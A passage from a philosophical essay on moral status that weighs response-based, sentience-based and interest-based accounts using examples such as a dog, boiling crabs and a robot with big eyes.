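People might also converge for a bad reason. Perhaps nearly everyone, however well informed, would still care about a robot if its eyes were big enough. The resulting standard would be consistent, stable and almost unanimous, but it would give moral status to a machine that feels nothing. The theorist will want to correct this response as a bias, but needs to explain why it is one. Ignorance and self-interest are fairly easy to identify without deciding what matters morally, but other biases are not. For example, Ana's special love for her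 dog distorts her judgement if her history with the dog has no bearing on its moral status. But a relational theorist thinks this history gives the dog its moral status, so Ana ought to consider it rather than correct for it.

### Disagreement about sentience

Defenders of human-based views can answer that other views have the same problem. People disagree about which animals and machines are sentient, and about whether sentience is what matters. They may also use the same word for different properties, as Barrow illustrates with two definitions of autonomy. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count a system as autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also require it to perceive its environment and learn from experience. A kitchen timer arguably meets the first definition but certainly not the second.

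Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen score how likely it is that crabs feel pain, and give 9, 1 and 4, the same numbers they gave for their concern for Ana's dog. This is a different kind of disagreement, because whether a crab feels pain in boiling water doesn't depend on what they think. Either Ana or Ben is badly wrong, and research on crabs might show which. Replacing Ana with Dita would change the average without affecting whether the crab feels pain. The average summarizes what three people believe, which a cautious cook might find useful.

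If people's actual responses create moral status, by contrast, the dog's status changes when Ana moves away. In reply to Danaher, Müller distinguishes what people have sufficient grounds to believe from what is the case. People who apply an entity-based standard can contradict each other, change their minds and treat similar animals differently. They can recognise these as faults in their judgements because the standard itself doesn't have them.

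Part of the reply still holds. Barrow writes that an approach based on properties gives intuitive guidance, because a being either has the property or lacks it. But this guides only people who can find out whether the being has it. A parliament that is split over whether crabs are sentient still has to vote on how restaurants may kill them, and it may well end up with inconsistent laws. Sentience may also have borderline cases that no research could settle. Even so, a vague fact is different from one that depends on opinion. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but whether he is bald doesn't depend on what other people think.

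The disagreement about whether sentience is what matters for moral status is harder to dismiss, because more research on crabs won't settle it. Someone who thinks all moral truths depend on human responses will say that the answer to this question does too. But then the wrongness of torturing people depends on human responses in the same way. That may be the right account of morality, but it gives no special reason to base the moral status of dogs on how people feel about dogs.

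### Conflicting interests

Human-interest views can have the same faults. Suppose the stray saves Chen £60 a year by keeping rats out of his shed, costs Ben £90 a year in torn rubbish bags, and makes no difference to Ana. If each person goes by their own interests, Chen has a reason to protect the dog and Ben has a reason to get rid of it. If a benefit to any one person is enough, the dog is protected, but so is almost every nuisance, since most nuisances benefit somebody. If the benefit must go to a majority or to the group as a whole, the dog is not protected, because only Chen gains and the three together lose £30 a year. If Ben then buys a bin with a lid, the bags stop tearing and the group gains £60 a year, so the dog deserves protection by the group standard. An identical dog on a street without rats does not.

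This isn't contradictory, because the dog does help Chen and harm Ben. Interests are also easier to reconcile than feelings, since Chen could have paid for the bin. A town can sensibly change its policy on strays when the costs change. The instability is a fault only if someone offers the result as an account of the dog's moral status.

Contractualists avoid most of these problems by looking for one set of rules that everyone could accept, so the rules don't depend on who happens to live in a place at a given time. Kant's causal argument does not avoid them, because it gives a reason not to kick dogs only to people whom the kicking would harden toward other people. Kant's duty to oneself, however, applies to everyone if cruelty itself violates it.
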